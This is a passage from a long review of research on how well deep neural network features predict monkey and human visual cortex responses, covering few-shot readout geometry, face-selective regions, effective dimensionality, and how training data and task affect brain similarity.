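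The correct design scored highest for most layers, but a different design scored higher for several layers of three of the networks. When the target was ResNet-18, which passes signals only forwards, the best match for some layers was CORnet-S, which has feedback connections. A neuroscientist who got the same result from real neurons might have concluded that the brain area uses feedback. Conditions were also better than in any real experiment, since the simulated recordings had no noise and the correct design was among the candidates. With a measure closely related to representational similarity, the correct design always scored highest, but some wrong designs scored nearly as high.

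Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, added realistic noise and used human judgements instead of neurons. They started from about 4.5 million human choices of the odd one out among three pictures. They fitted each of 20 vision networks to these choices by a linear transformation of its features. They then used one fitted network to generate artificial choices, with as much random variation as the human ones, and fitted all 20 networks to those from scratch. Finally, they checked whether the network that had generated the choices predicted them best.

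Fitting to 4.2 million artificial answers identified the network that had generated them less than 80% of the time, and fitting to 100,000 identified it less than half the time. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. The errors were systematic, since one version of CLIP often fit best when another network had generated the answers. Giving every network the same number of features didn't help. Less flexible fits identified the right network more often but predicted human answers less well.

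Avitan and Golan say that their results can't show how severe the problem is for neural recordings, which are continuous and involve many sites at once. Han and colleagues' simulation suggests that it exists there too. The problem affects claims that one network resembles the cortex more than another because it scores a little higher. The HMO result doesn't depend on such a narrow ranking. HMO beat the alternatives by a factor of about two, and the claim about unseen categories requires only that weighted sums of its features can reproduce IT responses to objects it wasn't tuned on.

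### Does prediction show a shared mechanism?

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) make the more basic objection that good predictions don't show that two systems work alike. A digital clock can perfectly predict the time shown on a mechanical clock, although they share no parts. Scoring a network on a large set of varied images doesn't show which properties of the images produce the score, and the network may be using properties that the brain ignores.

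Their best evidence is an experiment by Dujmović and colleagues, who trained a network on photographs that each contained a small patch of pixels. The patch's position indicated the category, so the network could classify the pictures without using the objects in them. When the researchers placed the patches far apart for categories that evoked very different responses in monkey IT, the network's representational similarity to IT rose to about that of a network trained on ordinary photographs. In unpublished work, the same group found that neural predictivity also rose sharply when the images contained the patches.

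The HMO images had no such added patches, and their random backgrounds removed one natural shortcut, but others could remain. Texture and shape are correlated in most pictures, and networks often classify by texture where people use shape. Bowers and colleagues note that CORnet-S, which its makers called the best current model of the ventral stream, relies largely on texture. A network's texture features might therefore predict neurons that respond to shape. The ideal-observer control doesn't address this possibility, because it only rules out category labels as the explanation.

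They also raise practical problems. Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour, based its IT ranking at the time on three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. Untrained networks also often predict brain responses fairly well, so only a trained network's improvement over them can be credited to learning from categories.

The study most relevant to unseen categories is an MRI study by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, which Bowers and colleagues describe. It used representational similarity to compare many networks with human visual cortex, for both familiar and novel objects. With familiar objects, only the networks' early layers matched well, and only with V1. With novel objects, no layer of any network matched well. This conflicts with the 2014 results, though differences in method could explain some of the discrepancy. MRI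 pools the activity of many neurons, and Yamins and colleagues allowed fitted weights before they compared populations. The discrepancy is a good reason not to extend the monkey result to people, or to truly unfamiliar shapes, without new evidence.

The journal printed the article together with replies from other researchers. Golan, who later co-wrote the 2025 study of human judgements, and colleagues accept that current networks fail many psychological tests. They deny that this counts against neural networks in general, because a network is a way of stating a hypothesis precisely, and each failure leads to a better hypothesis. They also argue that a good model should explain results from both controlled experiments and large sets of natural images, and that only models that take in actual images can attempt the second. Summerfield and Thompson take a middle position in *Thinking beyond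 the ventral stream* (2023). They agree that networks miss much of what psychologists know about vision, but recommend better tasks, such as understanding scenes and preparing actions, rather than giving up on deep learning.

Other replies side with the critics. Gur calls the gap between networks and the visual cortex unbridgeable. Kellman and colleagues describe a case where similarity scores were a poor guide to what networks could recognise. Earlier researchers had used representational similarity to argue that networks trained on photographs also capture what people see in line drawings. Kellman's group gave outline drawings to two such networks, and neither network's first guess was ever right. For 78% of the objects, picking an ImageNet category at random would have worked better.

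Much of this argument is about what "model" means. If a model has to share the brain's mechanisms, predicting firing rates is not enough, and Bowers and colleagues are right to ask for experiments that change one property of the image at a time. But the question here is whether features learned from some categories predict the cortex's responses to others, and the 2014 evidence on that is direct.

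### When the test images differ from the fitting images

Most studies divide their images at random into a fitting set and a test set, so they test predictions only on images similar to those used for fitting. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) deliberately made the test images differ in distribution from the fitting images. They used a much larger set of recordings, covering 8,233 natural images in over 300 categories, from seven monkeys over 109 sessions. Most of the recordings came from the middle and front parts of IT.

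In one version they fitted the weights on the three-quarters of images with the lowest contrast and tested on the quarter with the highest. They did the same for hue, saturation, brightness and colour temperature, and also held out the lowest quarter or a band in the middle. They compared the scores with those from a random division. (Their noise correction divides by $\rho^2$ instead of $\rho$, which raises every score but should affect a ratio of two scores much less.)

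For the high-end test sets, prediction accuracy fell to between 20% of its usual level, for a vision transformer tested on highly saturated images, and 66%, for CLIP tested on images with a high colour temperature. All eight networks lost accuracy, including DINOv2, and using an earlier layer didn't prevent it. Some of the fall may be statistical, because responses probably vary less when every test image is highly saturated, and a narrower range makes a high correlation harder to achieve. That seems unlikely to explain the 80% loss in the worst case.

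A second test resembles the distance experiments on ImageNet. Madan and colleagues picked a random image, ranked the others by the distance of their ResNet-18 features from it, and fitted the weights on images from the nearest 80%. Predictions were worse for images between the 90th and 95th percentiles, and worse still for images beyond the 95th. Scores tended to be lower in sessions where the test images lay further from their nearest fitting images, with a rank correlation of −0.49.

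These results may not contradict the half-category test, in which weights fitted on four categories carried over to four others. Fitted weights may carry over more easily to new categories in the same style of picture than to new colours or contrasts. The scoring also differed, since Yamins and colleagues scored the arrangement of whole objects and Madan and colleagues scored single sites. Nobody can say which difference matters more, because Madan and colleagues held out images by colour and distance but never by category, although their images had category labels.

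The experiment also doesn't show whether the fall comes from the networks' features or from the weights that map those features to neural responses. Madan and colleagues point out that their natural images probably resembled what the networks had trained on. In that case the features were adequate and the weights failed, because weights fitted on dull pictures can't reliably predict a site's response to vivid colours. The okapi readout that relied on foliage had the same problem. More varied fitting images would fix it, but a monkey can look at only a limited number of pictures.

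Features tuned on one set of categories can, with newly fitted weights, predict about half of the explainable response of monkey IT to other everyday objects. They do so better than category labels or hand-built models, and weights fitted on some categories preserve the broad arrangement of others. The evidence comes from two monkeys and eight broad categories. It doesn't establish that the network and the cortex compute their features in the same way, or that the fitted weights will hold for very different pictures.

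## Does visual cortex hold a general set of features for new categories?

The visual cortex of adult monkeys seems to hold a general set of features for new categories. A weighted sum of responses in IT cortex can separate everyday objects, and even letters and English words, that nobody had taught the animals to recognise. It is less certain whether people learn new categories by forming such sums, or how far the features depend on what an animal saw when it was young.

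### What a common basis would mean

Yamins argues that the ventral stream is badly suited to transmitting a faithful picture. Each stage can lose information about the image but never add any, so a longer chain preserves less of it. The many stages make more sense if they put useful information into a form that a simple decoder can use, and discard details such as exact pixel values. By "simple" he means a weighted sum followed by one elementary nonlinear step, which is roughly what a single neuron can do.

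The signals leaving the eye must already contain the information that a picture shows a face, since people can tell by looking, but that information is tangled up with everything else. Turning or relighting one face can change the pixels drastically, while pictures of two different people can be very close pixel by pixel. In Yamins's account, the ventral stream untangles these signals into the common basis described earlier, from which decoders can read category, position, individual identity, lighting and material.

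If learning a new category requires only a new readout, responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex must distinguish that category from others before anyone learns it. A readout trained on fixed IT responses should also learn about as quickly as a real learner and make similar mistakes.

### Reading objects out of IT

In *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005) trained simple classifiers on the activity of about 100 IT neurons. From as little as 12.5 milliseconds of activity, the classifiers could identify both the object on the screen and its category, and they still worked when the object changed position or size.

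Successful decoding is fairly weak evidence on its own, because a classifier may use information that the brain ignores. In *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) also checked whether the readout does well and badly on the same tasks as people. They used the same 5,760 images of 64 objects as Yamins and colleagues' 2014 study, and the same number of IT sites (168). They defined 64 recognition tests, such as telling cars from everything else, one car from seven others, or one face from seven others, at up to three levels of variation in position, size and angle.

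The 104 people who took the tests were scored with d′, a measure of sensitivity that doesn't depend on a bias towards one answer. On a yes-or-no question, a d′ of 5 corresponds to 99.4% correct, a d′ of 2 to 84.1% and a d′ of 0.5 to 59.9%. People averaged 3.46 on broad categories, 1.49 on cars and 0.50 on faces, which were computer-generated and hard to tell apart.

Majaj and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier for each label to the IT responses to some of the images, tested it on others, and measured the rank correlation between the resulting 64 scores and the human ones. A typical individual's scores have a rank correlation of 0.93 with those of the whole group. Classifiers that used about 100 or more IT sites had correlations within the range of individual people. No classifier based on V4, pixels, a model of V1 or the computer-vision features of the time reached that range.

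V4 classifiers beat people on some tests, but they tended to do well on different tests than people did. V4 neurons respond to smaller parts of the visual field than IT neurons do, so Majaj and colleagues repeated the comparison with every object in the centre of the image. The correlation with people's performance was 0.87 for IT and −0.20 for V4.

A readout would need an estimated 60,000 or so IT neurons to match both human accuracy and the human pattern. That figure is extrapolated from 168 sites, and the comparison assumes that monkeys and people find the same tests hard. The result is still strong evidence that one set of responses serves many different recognition tasks. It is weaker evidence about new categories because, although the readouts were new, the study didn't control which kinds of object the monkeys had seen before.

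### Letters and words in monkeys that can't read

Writing is a better test of novelty because it is only a few thousand years old, too recent for primates to have evolved brain mechanisms for it. Rajalingham, Kar and colleagues (2020), in *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, recorded from 510 IT sites and 277 V4 sites in four macaques while the animals viewed strings of letters. The monkeys had no training with letters and were rewarded only for holding their gaze still.

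The main task was to separate 308 four-letter English words from 308 nonsense strings, each with one vowel and three consonants. Rajalingham and colleagues fitted linear classifiers on 90% of the strings and tested them on the rest. Monkeys don't know what the words mean, so a classifier can succeed on new strings only by using visual patterns that are common in English spelling. The researchers compared the results with those of six baboons that another team had trained on the same task.

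| | Correct on new strings (%) | Match to the baboons' pattern of errors |
|---|---|---|
| IT, 510 sites | 76 | 0.64 |
| V4, 277 sites | 57 | 0.11 |
| Typical trained baboon | 72 | 0.67 |

(Guessing gives 50%. The last column is a correlation corrected for noise, and the baboon's entry compares it with the other baboons.)

Readouts of IT also identified single letters and pairs of letters across changes in size and case, and did better than readouts of V4. The last layer of CORnet-S, the network model of the ventral stream with feedback connections, did about as well as IT. This result is connected to the engineering tests because the network and the monkey's cortex both had usable features for a task that neither had been trained on.

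No single site was a word detector. About 10% of sites had a weak preference for words or for nonsense strings, and these sites weren't clustered in the cortex. Most sites responded to many letters. A typical site responded differently to the two sides in 3 of the 29 tests that used varied sizes and cases. We would expect this of a feature basis, where information about a category is in the pattern across many units.

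The monkeys had no supervised experience with letters, but they may have seen print around the laboratory, and they saw each image dozens of times during the recordings. Letters may also be an unusually easy new category. Rajalingham and colleagues discuss the theory that the world's scripts settled on shapes that the primate visual system already encodes well. If so, success with letters is weaker evidence of how IT would handle an arbitrary new category.

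### Learning a category from a few examples

The readouts so far had plenty of labelled images to learn from, whereas people can often pick up a new kind of object from one or two examples. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, worked out when a fixed set of features allows this. Their learner is about the simplest one possible:

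1. Take $m$ example images of category $a$ and $m$ of category $b$, and record the feature vector, or the pattern of neural responses, for each.
2. Average the vectors within each category. The two averages are the prototypes.
3. Assign a new image to the category whose prototype is nearer.

A single downstream neuron could do this, with input weights equal to the difference between the two prototypes and a threshold halfway between them.

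All the images of one category form a cloud of points. The theory predicts the error from a few measurements of the two clouds:

- $R_a^2$ is the spread of category $a$, the average squared distance of its images from the centre of the cloud.
- $s$ is the signal, the squared distance between the two centres divided by $R_a^2$.
- $D_a$ is the dimension, roughly the number of independent directions along which the images of category $a$ vary. With $r_i^2$ for the spread along direction $i$, it equals $(\sum r_i^2)^2 / \sum r_i^4$. Spread divided equally among 25 directions gives 25, and spread along a single direction gives 1.
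- $o_a$ is the overlap, $s$ times the share of category $a$'s spread that lies along the line joining the centres. $o_b$ is the same for category $b$.

The signal-to-noise ratio for new images of category $a$ is then

$$\text{SNR}_a = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{s + \left(R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1\right)/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{m D_a} + \dfrac{o_b}{m} + o_a}}$$

and the error is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds $\text{SNR}_a$. A ratio of 0 gives 50% error, 1 gives 16% and 2 gives 2.3%.

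Take two categories with equal spread, no overlap, $s = 0.2$ and $D = 25$. With one example of each, the top of the formula is 0.2 and the root is $\sqrt{1/25} = 0.2$, so the ratio is 0.5 and the error is 31%. With four examples the root falls to 0.1, the ratio rises to 1 and the error drops to 16%. The other rows change one thing at a time:

| Case | 1 example | 4 examples | Unlimited examples |
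|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 0.2$, $D = 25$, equal spread, no overlap | 31% | 16% | 0% |
| Dimension 100 instead of 25 | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| 5% of each category's spread lies along the line between centres | 34% | 25% | 16% |
| Category $b$ has 10% less spread than $a$ (error on $a$) | 40% | 19% | 0% |

These two clouds overlap heavily in the ordinary sense, because their centres are less than half as far apart as a typical image is from its own centre. The class-distance normalised variance that Galanti and colleagues use would be 5, far too large for their theorem to guarantee anything. Yet four examples are enough for 84% accuracy.

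This is because distances become predictable in many dimensions. If the spread is 1 and there is one example per category, the squared distance from a new image averages 2 to the example of its own category and 2.2 to the other example. Chance variation hides this difference if the images vary along only a few directions, but mostly cancels if they vary along many, which makes the difference reliable. Surprisingly, then, it helps if images of the same category differ from one another in many ways. In this case, quadrupling the dimension helps as much as quadrupling the number of examples.

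More examples can't remove the overlap, which sets the 16% floor in the third row. That floor depends only on the directional variance that Luthra and colleagues measure.

The last row describes a cause of lopsided mistakes. A single image from a widely scattered category is probably far from that category's centre, so new images from the category often fall nearer the tighter category's prototype. With one example of each flower, a readout of network features correctly recognised 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos in a test between the two.

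The formula keeps only the largest terms. Kishida writes out the smaller ones in *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, and including them could raise the first row from 31% and 16% to about 36% and 19%. The approximation is therefore rough for one example and decent for about three or more.

### How well it works in networks and in IT

Sorscher and colleagues tested the prototype rule on a ResNet-50 that was trained on ImageNet-1K and then frozen. They used the rule to tell apart every pair of 1,000 other ImageNet categories, such as "coati" and "numbat". It was right 92.0% of the time with one example per category and 98.6% with five, only slightly below its score on the trained categories. An untrained copy of the network averaged 56% with five examples. The clouds for new and trained categories had largely similar shapes, and accuracy on new categories rose steadily with the number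 of categories used in training.

These scores look much higher than those on miniImageNet mainly because the task is easier. It has two options instead of five, and a random pair is often two very different things, such as a gull and a pizza. Sorscher and colleagues also chose the new categories because they had many images, not because they were far from the trained ones.

For the cortex they used the recordings from Majaj and colleagues' study, and treated each of the 64 objects as a category to learn from five images:

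| Source of the features | Accuracy on pairs of objects (%) |
|---|---|
| V4 | 69 |
| IT | 84 |
| AlexNet | 80 |
| ResNet-50 | 93 |

A simulated V1 performed barely above chance. The formula predicted the errors for IT well, and IT and the networks tended to confuse the same pairs. IT might do better with more natural pictures, since these were grey, computer-generated scenes and AlexNet's score rose to 94% on ImageNet photographs. The number of electrodes probably didn't limit IT's performance much. In theory, reading from only $M$ neurons divides the ratio by $\sqrt{1 + D/M}$, so with a measured dimension $D$ of about 12 in IT, using 200 neurons lowers the ratio by about 3%.

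This test shows that IT responses are arranged so that a very simple rule could learn quickly from them. It was a calculation on stored recordings, and no monkey learned anything during it. The 64 objects were new to the simulated readout but may not have been new to the animals.

The comparison also revealed a difference between networks and brains that accuracy scores don't show. In trained networks, the dimension of the clouds grows enormously in the early layers and shrinks in the late ones. In macaques, it shrinks from the simulated V1 to V4 and then grows again in IT. V4 makes up for its low dimension with a larger distance between categories. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) applied the same measurements to functional MRI data from people. Areas that supported accurate classification differed from those that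 didn't mainly in the distance between category centres, whereas across most network layers the main factor was dimension. The cortex and the networks seem to produce similarly useful features in somewhat different ways.

### Do people learn by changing only the readout?

Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this on human behaviour in *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* They collected about 371,000 trials in which people learned to recognise unfamiliar three-dimensional objects, and compared the learning curves with those of 2,408 models. Each model combined fixed features from an image-processing network with a simple rule that adjusted a single linear readout after each trial. Models that used the deep layers of good networks came close to human learning, but none explained all of the repeatable human behaviour.

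That is good support for the idea that a fixed set of features and a new readout can account for much of adult learning. The shortfall is hard to interpret because it could come from using a network's features instead of a person's, from the learning rule, or from small changes in IT during practice.

Sorscher and colleagues' theory offers a sharper test that needs no recordings. If people use the prototype rule, they should make the same lopsided mistakes, taking members of the more variable category for members of the tighter one far more often than the reverse. If their mistakes don't show this pattern, they may be using knowledge about how much categories usually vary, which the two category averages don't contain.

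Another possibility is that learning draws on more than IT. *Leveraging Prior Concept Learning Improves Generalization From Few Examples in Computational Models of Human Object Recognition* notes that processing continues into the anterior temporal lobe, where responses reflect whole concepts without the details of individual examples. Someone seeing a platypus for the first time can use what they know about similar animals. Learning the new category would still be a readout from fixed features, but those features would include previously learned categories.

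### Regions that prefer faces, words and places

The main objection to a common set of features is that some parts of the cortex respond most to particular categories. In people, the fusiform face area (FFA) responds most to faces, the extrastriate body area to bodies, the visual word form area to written words and the retrosplenial cortex to places. If faces needed their own processing, features learned for other objects wouldn't be enough to recognise them, and the same might hold for other categories.

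Neural networks give this worry some support. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs et al., 2022) found that networks trained to recognise objects did poorly at recognising individual faces, and vice versa. A network trained on both tasks split into largely separate systems. The first result resembles ImageNet networks' trouble with makes of sports car, since ImageNet's labels never require a network to tell two people apart. The second is a bigger problem for the common-basis idea, because it suggests that sharing all the features across faces and objects hurts performance even when the training covers both.

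A preference for faces could still come from general features rather than face-specific ones. Vinken and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, recorded from sites in and around the face-preferring patches of macaque IT while the monkeys viewed hundreds of non-face objects. A site's responses to these objects alone predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Features from networks trained on general objects captured this relationship, although the networks' training photographs included faces.

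Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity and functional specialization*, removed that weakness. They trained networks from random weights, without category labels, to predict functional MRI responses in each of the four human regions, using about 35,000 photographs that four people had viewed. They then located the part of each picture that drove each unit and measured its overlap with hand-labelled regions of the picture. The overlap score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

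Units in the FFA network detected heads, with a median score of about 0.13. Khosla and Wehbe then retrained the network on photographs without people. The median fell to about 0.08, but 1,935 units still responded best to heads, down from 2,192. The result held when they also removed all animals. The network predicted the FFA's responses to pictures with people slightly better than to pictures without them.

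Their explanation is that the FFA acts as a filter for certain shapes, such as small circles inside a larger one, which appear in many photographs. Faces contain many of these shapes, so they drive the filter hardest. A network can learn the filter from clocks, plates and car fronts, and will then respond to faces. In machine vision terms, this is transfer to an unseen category, with brain responses in place of labels. The training images may still have included some faces on posters or toys that were not labeled "person", but probably too few to produce an effect this large.

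The regions did differ in what they were good for. Khosla and Wehbe froze each network and fitted linear readouts for four tasks. On recognising 20 individual people, the scores were:

| Features | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| FFA network | 85 |
| Networks for the other three regions | 79–80 |
| Network trained on ImageNet | 78 |
| Network trained to recognise faces | 96 |

The word-area network was best at naming letters, by a small margin, and the place-area network was best among the four at classifying room layouts. So the filters are general, since each one responds to many kinds of thing, but each set is also specialised, separating some kinds better than others. The gap between 85% and 79% is modest, and the other networks provided most of what the FFA network did for faces. No set performed nearly as well as features trained on faces.

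When Khosla and Wehbe trained one network on the whole ventral visual cortex, they found units for heads, bodies, written signs and food, and a few for scene elements like sky and windows. They found none for cars, doors, chairs or the many other concepts they checked. Functional MRI could have missed small clusters of neurons for these concepts. But if the finding is right, the brain must recognise chairs from a pattern spread across features that also serve other things. The common-basis hypothesis would then apply to most categories.

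### Monkeys raised without faces

In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, Arcaro and colleagues (2017) tested the role of experience by raising macaques that never saw faces and later scanning them. The animals did not develop the face-preferring patches that other macaques have, but they did develop patches for other categories, and the basic map of the visual field in their cortex was normal. They also lacked the preference for looking at faces that ordinary monkeys show from early on.

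This may not contradict the FFA result, in which a preference for faces emerged without any faces in the training set. Khosla and Wehbe acknowledge that their networks learned from the brains of adults who had seen faces all their lives. The adult FFA may respond to circles in all sorts of pictures and still owe its tuning to faces seen in infancy. The cortex would then be like a network whose features transfer widely but reflect its training set.

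Arcaro's scans show where the cortex responds more to faces than to other things, but not whether it can tell them apart. Rajalingham and colleagues' monkeys had no cluster of word-preferring sites, yet a linear readout could still separate words from nonsense. Fitting the same kind of readout to IT recordings from face-deprived monkeys would show whether they lack the features for faces or only the face patch.

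## Which training makes a network resemble visual cortex, and do such networks transfer better?

Networks trained on varied photographs tend to learn more general features, and to resemble visual cortex more closely, than untrained networks or networks trained on a narrow set of images. But among networks that already recognise objects well, further gains in recognition bring little or no improvement in predicting cortical responses, and the networks that recognise objects best may even predict them worse.

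### Features that vary in many directions

Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measured how well the same set of networks resembled visual cortex and transferred to new categories. They asked whether a network's features should vary along many independent directions or only a few. Many researchers had favored few, arguing that compression removes noise and irrelevant detail. The argument for many is that they allow a greater variety of readouts.

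Effective dimensionality puts a number on this. Principal component analysis finds the directions, all at right angles to each other, along which a set of feature vectors varies most. With $\lambda_i$ for the variance along direction $i$,

$$ED = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

This is Sorscher and colleagues' measure of dimension, applied to images of all kinds at once instead of images from a single category. For example, variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a dimension of 36/18 = 2.

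Elmoznino and Bonner computed this for 568 layers from 46 convolutional networks, mostly ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They used each layer's responses to 10,000 ImageNet photographs, after averaging each feature over all positions in the image. Some networks were trained with labels, some were trained without them, and some were untrained. The training images came from ImageNet or from Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes. For each layer they also measured neural predictivity on Majaj and colleagues' recordings from 168 IT sites.

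Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted IT responses better, and the correlation was strong. It also held among layers at the same depth, and separately among label-trained, self-supervised and untrained networks. Human fMRI gave a similar result for the lateral occipital region, which supports object recognition. The correlation was weaker in earlier visual areas and absent in monkey V1, although the V1 recordings used simple synthetic textures. Training raised effective dimensionality, and training on varied photographs raised it more than training on indoor scenes.

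To test transfer, Elmoznino and Bonner took 50 ImageNet-21K categories that none of the networks had been trained on. They applied Sorscher and colleagues' prototype rule to the frozen features, with 50 labelled images per category. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the right category comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Layers with high effective dimensionality did much better.

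The explanation is geometric, as in Sorscher and colleagues' theory. Suppose the images of a category evenly fill a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. Their typical distance from the centre along any single line through it is $1/\sqrt{d+2}$, which is 0.5 in two dimensions and 0.1 in 98. So in many dimensions, images spread less along the line joining two category averages, the only direction in which spread could cause a mistake. Elmoznino and Bonner found that in the real networks too, among layers of the same design and depth, the average distance along this line, relative to the size of the category's cloud of images, fell as effective dimensionality rose.

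However, the set of networks was very mixed, and included untrained networks and networks trained on indoor scenes, which unsurprisingly do poorly on new kinds of object. A correlation across such a set doesn't show that raising the dimensionality of an already good network would improve it.

### Is dimensionality the cause?

Elmoznino and Bonner's own simulations suggest that the link between a network's dimensionality and how well it predicts the cortex could be partly due to chance. A network whose features vary in many directions is more likely to include some that help predict a neuron than a network whose features vary in only one. High-dimensional networks should therefore predict IT better even if IT responses vary along only a few directions, and Elmoznino and Bonner say that their method can't reveal the dimensionality of the cortex. Fitting weights can't fully explain the correlation,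 though, because it also appeared with representational similarity, which involved no fitting.

A larger survey, *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024), compared 224 networks with fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. Its preprint, *What can 1.8 billion regressions tell us*, reported that effective dimensionality did not reliably indicate which trained networks predicted the cortex best. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that the survey mixed convolutional networks, transformers and other designs, and that design affects the measure whatever a network has learned. The survey also computed dimensionality without first averaging over positions, which weakened the link between dimensionality and cortical prediction in Elmoznino and Bonner's own data. The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim.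 Effective dimensionality may be useful for ranking networks of one design, but not for deciding whether a ResNet or a transformer is the better model of the cortex.

The measure also equates variance with importance. Rescaling a network's features so that every direction has the same variance raises effective dimensionality to its maximum without adding information. *Representation Biases* (2026) describes a related problem in ordinary training. Networks represent some features much more strongly than others, depending on factors such as complexity, so a direction with low variance may still be important.

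*Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* tests a different candidate, whether a network keeps information about an object's pose, lighting and background in directions separate from those that identify the object. Across many sets of recordings, networks with more of this separation tended to predict neurons better. Networks that were highly invariant to pose, having discarded information about it, did noticeably worse. This fits Yamins's view that decoders can read both pose and category from IT. It also resembles Kornblith and colleagues' finding that networks with tightly clustered categories transfer worse.

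### Everyday categories instead of dog breeds

ImageNet-1K has too many dog breeds and too few people, which should make networks trained on it resemble the cortex less if training images affect that resemblance. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021), in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, built ecoset to test this. It has more than 1.5 million images in 565 categories, and only 12.7% of the images are also in ImageNet-1K. The categories are nouns that are common in film and television subtitles and that people rate as concrete, including "man", "woman" and "child".

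In "An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models of human vision", Mehrer and colleagues trained AlexNet and a ten-layer network called vNet ten times each on ecoset and on ImageNet-1K. They used representational similarity analysis to compare the networks' features with fMRI responses in higher visual cortex, and deliberately did not reweight the features to fit the brain data.

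| fMRI data | Largest gain from ecoset, AlexNet | Largest gain from ecoset, vNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 natural scenes, 5 people | 13 | 17 |
| 92 isolated objects, 15 people | 12 | 9 |

(Gains are in percentage points of explainable variance, in the networks' final layers.)

The gain remained when the researchers trimmed both collections to the same number of categories and images per category. Most of the transfer experiments lacked this control. Ecoset helped most with similarities involving people and animals, even though only 19% of its images show them, compared with 39% in ImageNet-1K. A likely reason is that ecoset trains a network to separate dogs from cats and people rather than one terrier from another. Mehta and Bonner's finding that a handful of broad labels is enough to match visual cortex is consistent with this explanation.

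Mehrer and colleagues call the benefit modest, and later work supports that description. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* tested networks on objects shaped like animals, and an ecoset-trained AlexNet represented them in nearly the same way as an ImageNet-trained one. With fitted weights, the advantage almost disappears. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) estimated that, however many images were added, networks would reach a brain-match score of at most 0.50 with ecoset and 0.48 with ImageNet, where 1 is perfect.

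The range of training images has a clearer effect when it is very narrow. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* compared networks with the same architecture trained on objects, scenes or faces. Those trained on varied objects or scenes predicted responses in human category-preferring regions better than the one trained on faces. Conwell and colleagues found that the set of training images made the largest and most consistent difference of the properties they compared.

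Mehrer and colleagues didn't test whether ecoset features transfer better to new categories. These features might well transfer worse to tasks such as telling bird species apart, because recognizing everyday categories rarely requires such fine distinctions.

### Does the training task matter?

The Taskonomy project trained networks of one design, ResNet-50, on the same 4.5 million images for different tasks, which allows a fair comparison of the tasks. Cadena, Willeke and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, used 23 of these networks to predict the responses of single neurons in two macaques, 202 in V4 and 342 in V1.

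Networks trained to name the scene or the object predicted V4 best, with correlations of 0.412 and 0.409, respectively, between predicted and actual responses. Networks trained on tasks that involve three-dimensional shape came next. Those trained to find edges or key points in the flat image did no better than an untrained network. In V1 the training task mattered much less, and the best predictors included networks trained to estimate depth or to divide a picture into regions.

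| | V1 | V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best correlation with responses | 0.690 | 0.412 |
| Share of explainable variance, best network | 50% | 12.5% |
| Gain over an untrained network, weakest group of tasks | at least 74% of the best group's gain | 16% of the best group's gain |

Some non-semantic tasks captured aspects of V4 that a single semantic task missed. But a model that combined the scene and object networks was among the best, so semantic training may be enough to produce V4's known sensitivity to three-dimensional shape. The networks accounted for only an eighth of V4's explainable variance, though, and they were trained on indoor scenes, while the monkeys saw ImageNet photographs.

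A semantic task need not involve category labels. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte concluded in 2014 that only supervised models might explain IT, but the unsupervised models they tested were mostly hand-designed. Two later studies of modern self-supervised networks reached a different conclusion. Zhuang and colleagues reported in 2021 that such networks predicted responses in several areas of the monkey ventral stream at least as well as the best label-trained networks. In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (2022), Konkle and Alvarez trained a network to give similar features to different crops of one photograph and different features to other photographs it had recently seen. The network had no information about categories, but it still gave similar features to images of the same category. Its features matched fMRI responses along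 the human ventral stream about as well as those of label-trained networks.

The Taskonomy networks don't contradict this, because their 23 tasks don't include matching crops of the same photograph. An earlier survey by the same group, *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models* (Conwell et al., 2021), included both kinds of training. It found that category-trained and self-supervised networks predicted the brain better than networks trained on other tasks. Whether a network used convolution made very little difference.

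Self-supervised networks also caught up with label-trained ones on transfer. The best training for matching visual cortex may depend on the species, though. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* found that a self-supervised, shallow network working on low-resolution images reached 90% of the best possible score for mouse neurons, while a deep, label-trained network of the kind used for primates reached 56%.

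### How much comes from the fit

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, separated the effects of training and fitting. They compared nine convolutional designs, with 8 to 201 layers, with fMRI responses in human IT from 24 people who viewed 62 images. They tested each design trained on ImageNet and with random weights, using the features both as they were and after reweighting their main directions of variation to fit IT. They tested the reweighted features on new images and new people.

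| Share of explainable variance in human IT | Features as they are | Features reweighted to fit IT |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 12% | 21% |
| Trained on ImageNet | 19% | 48% |

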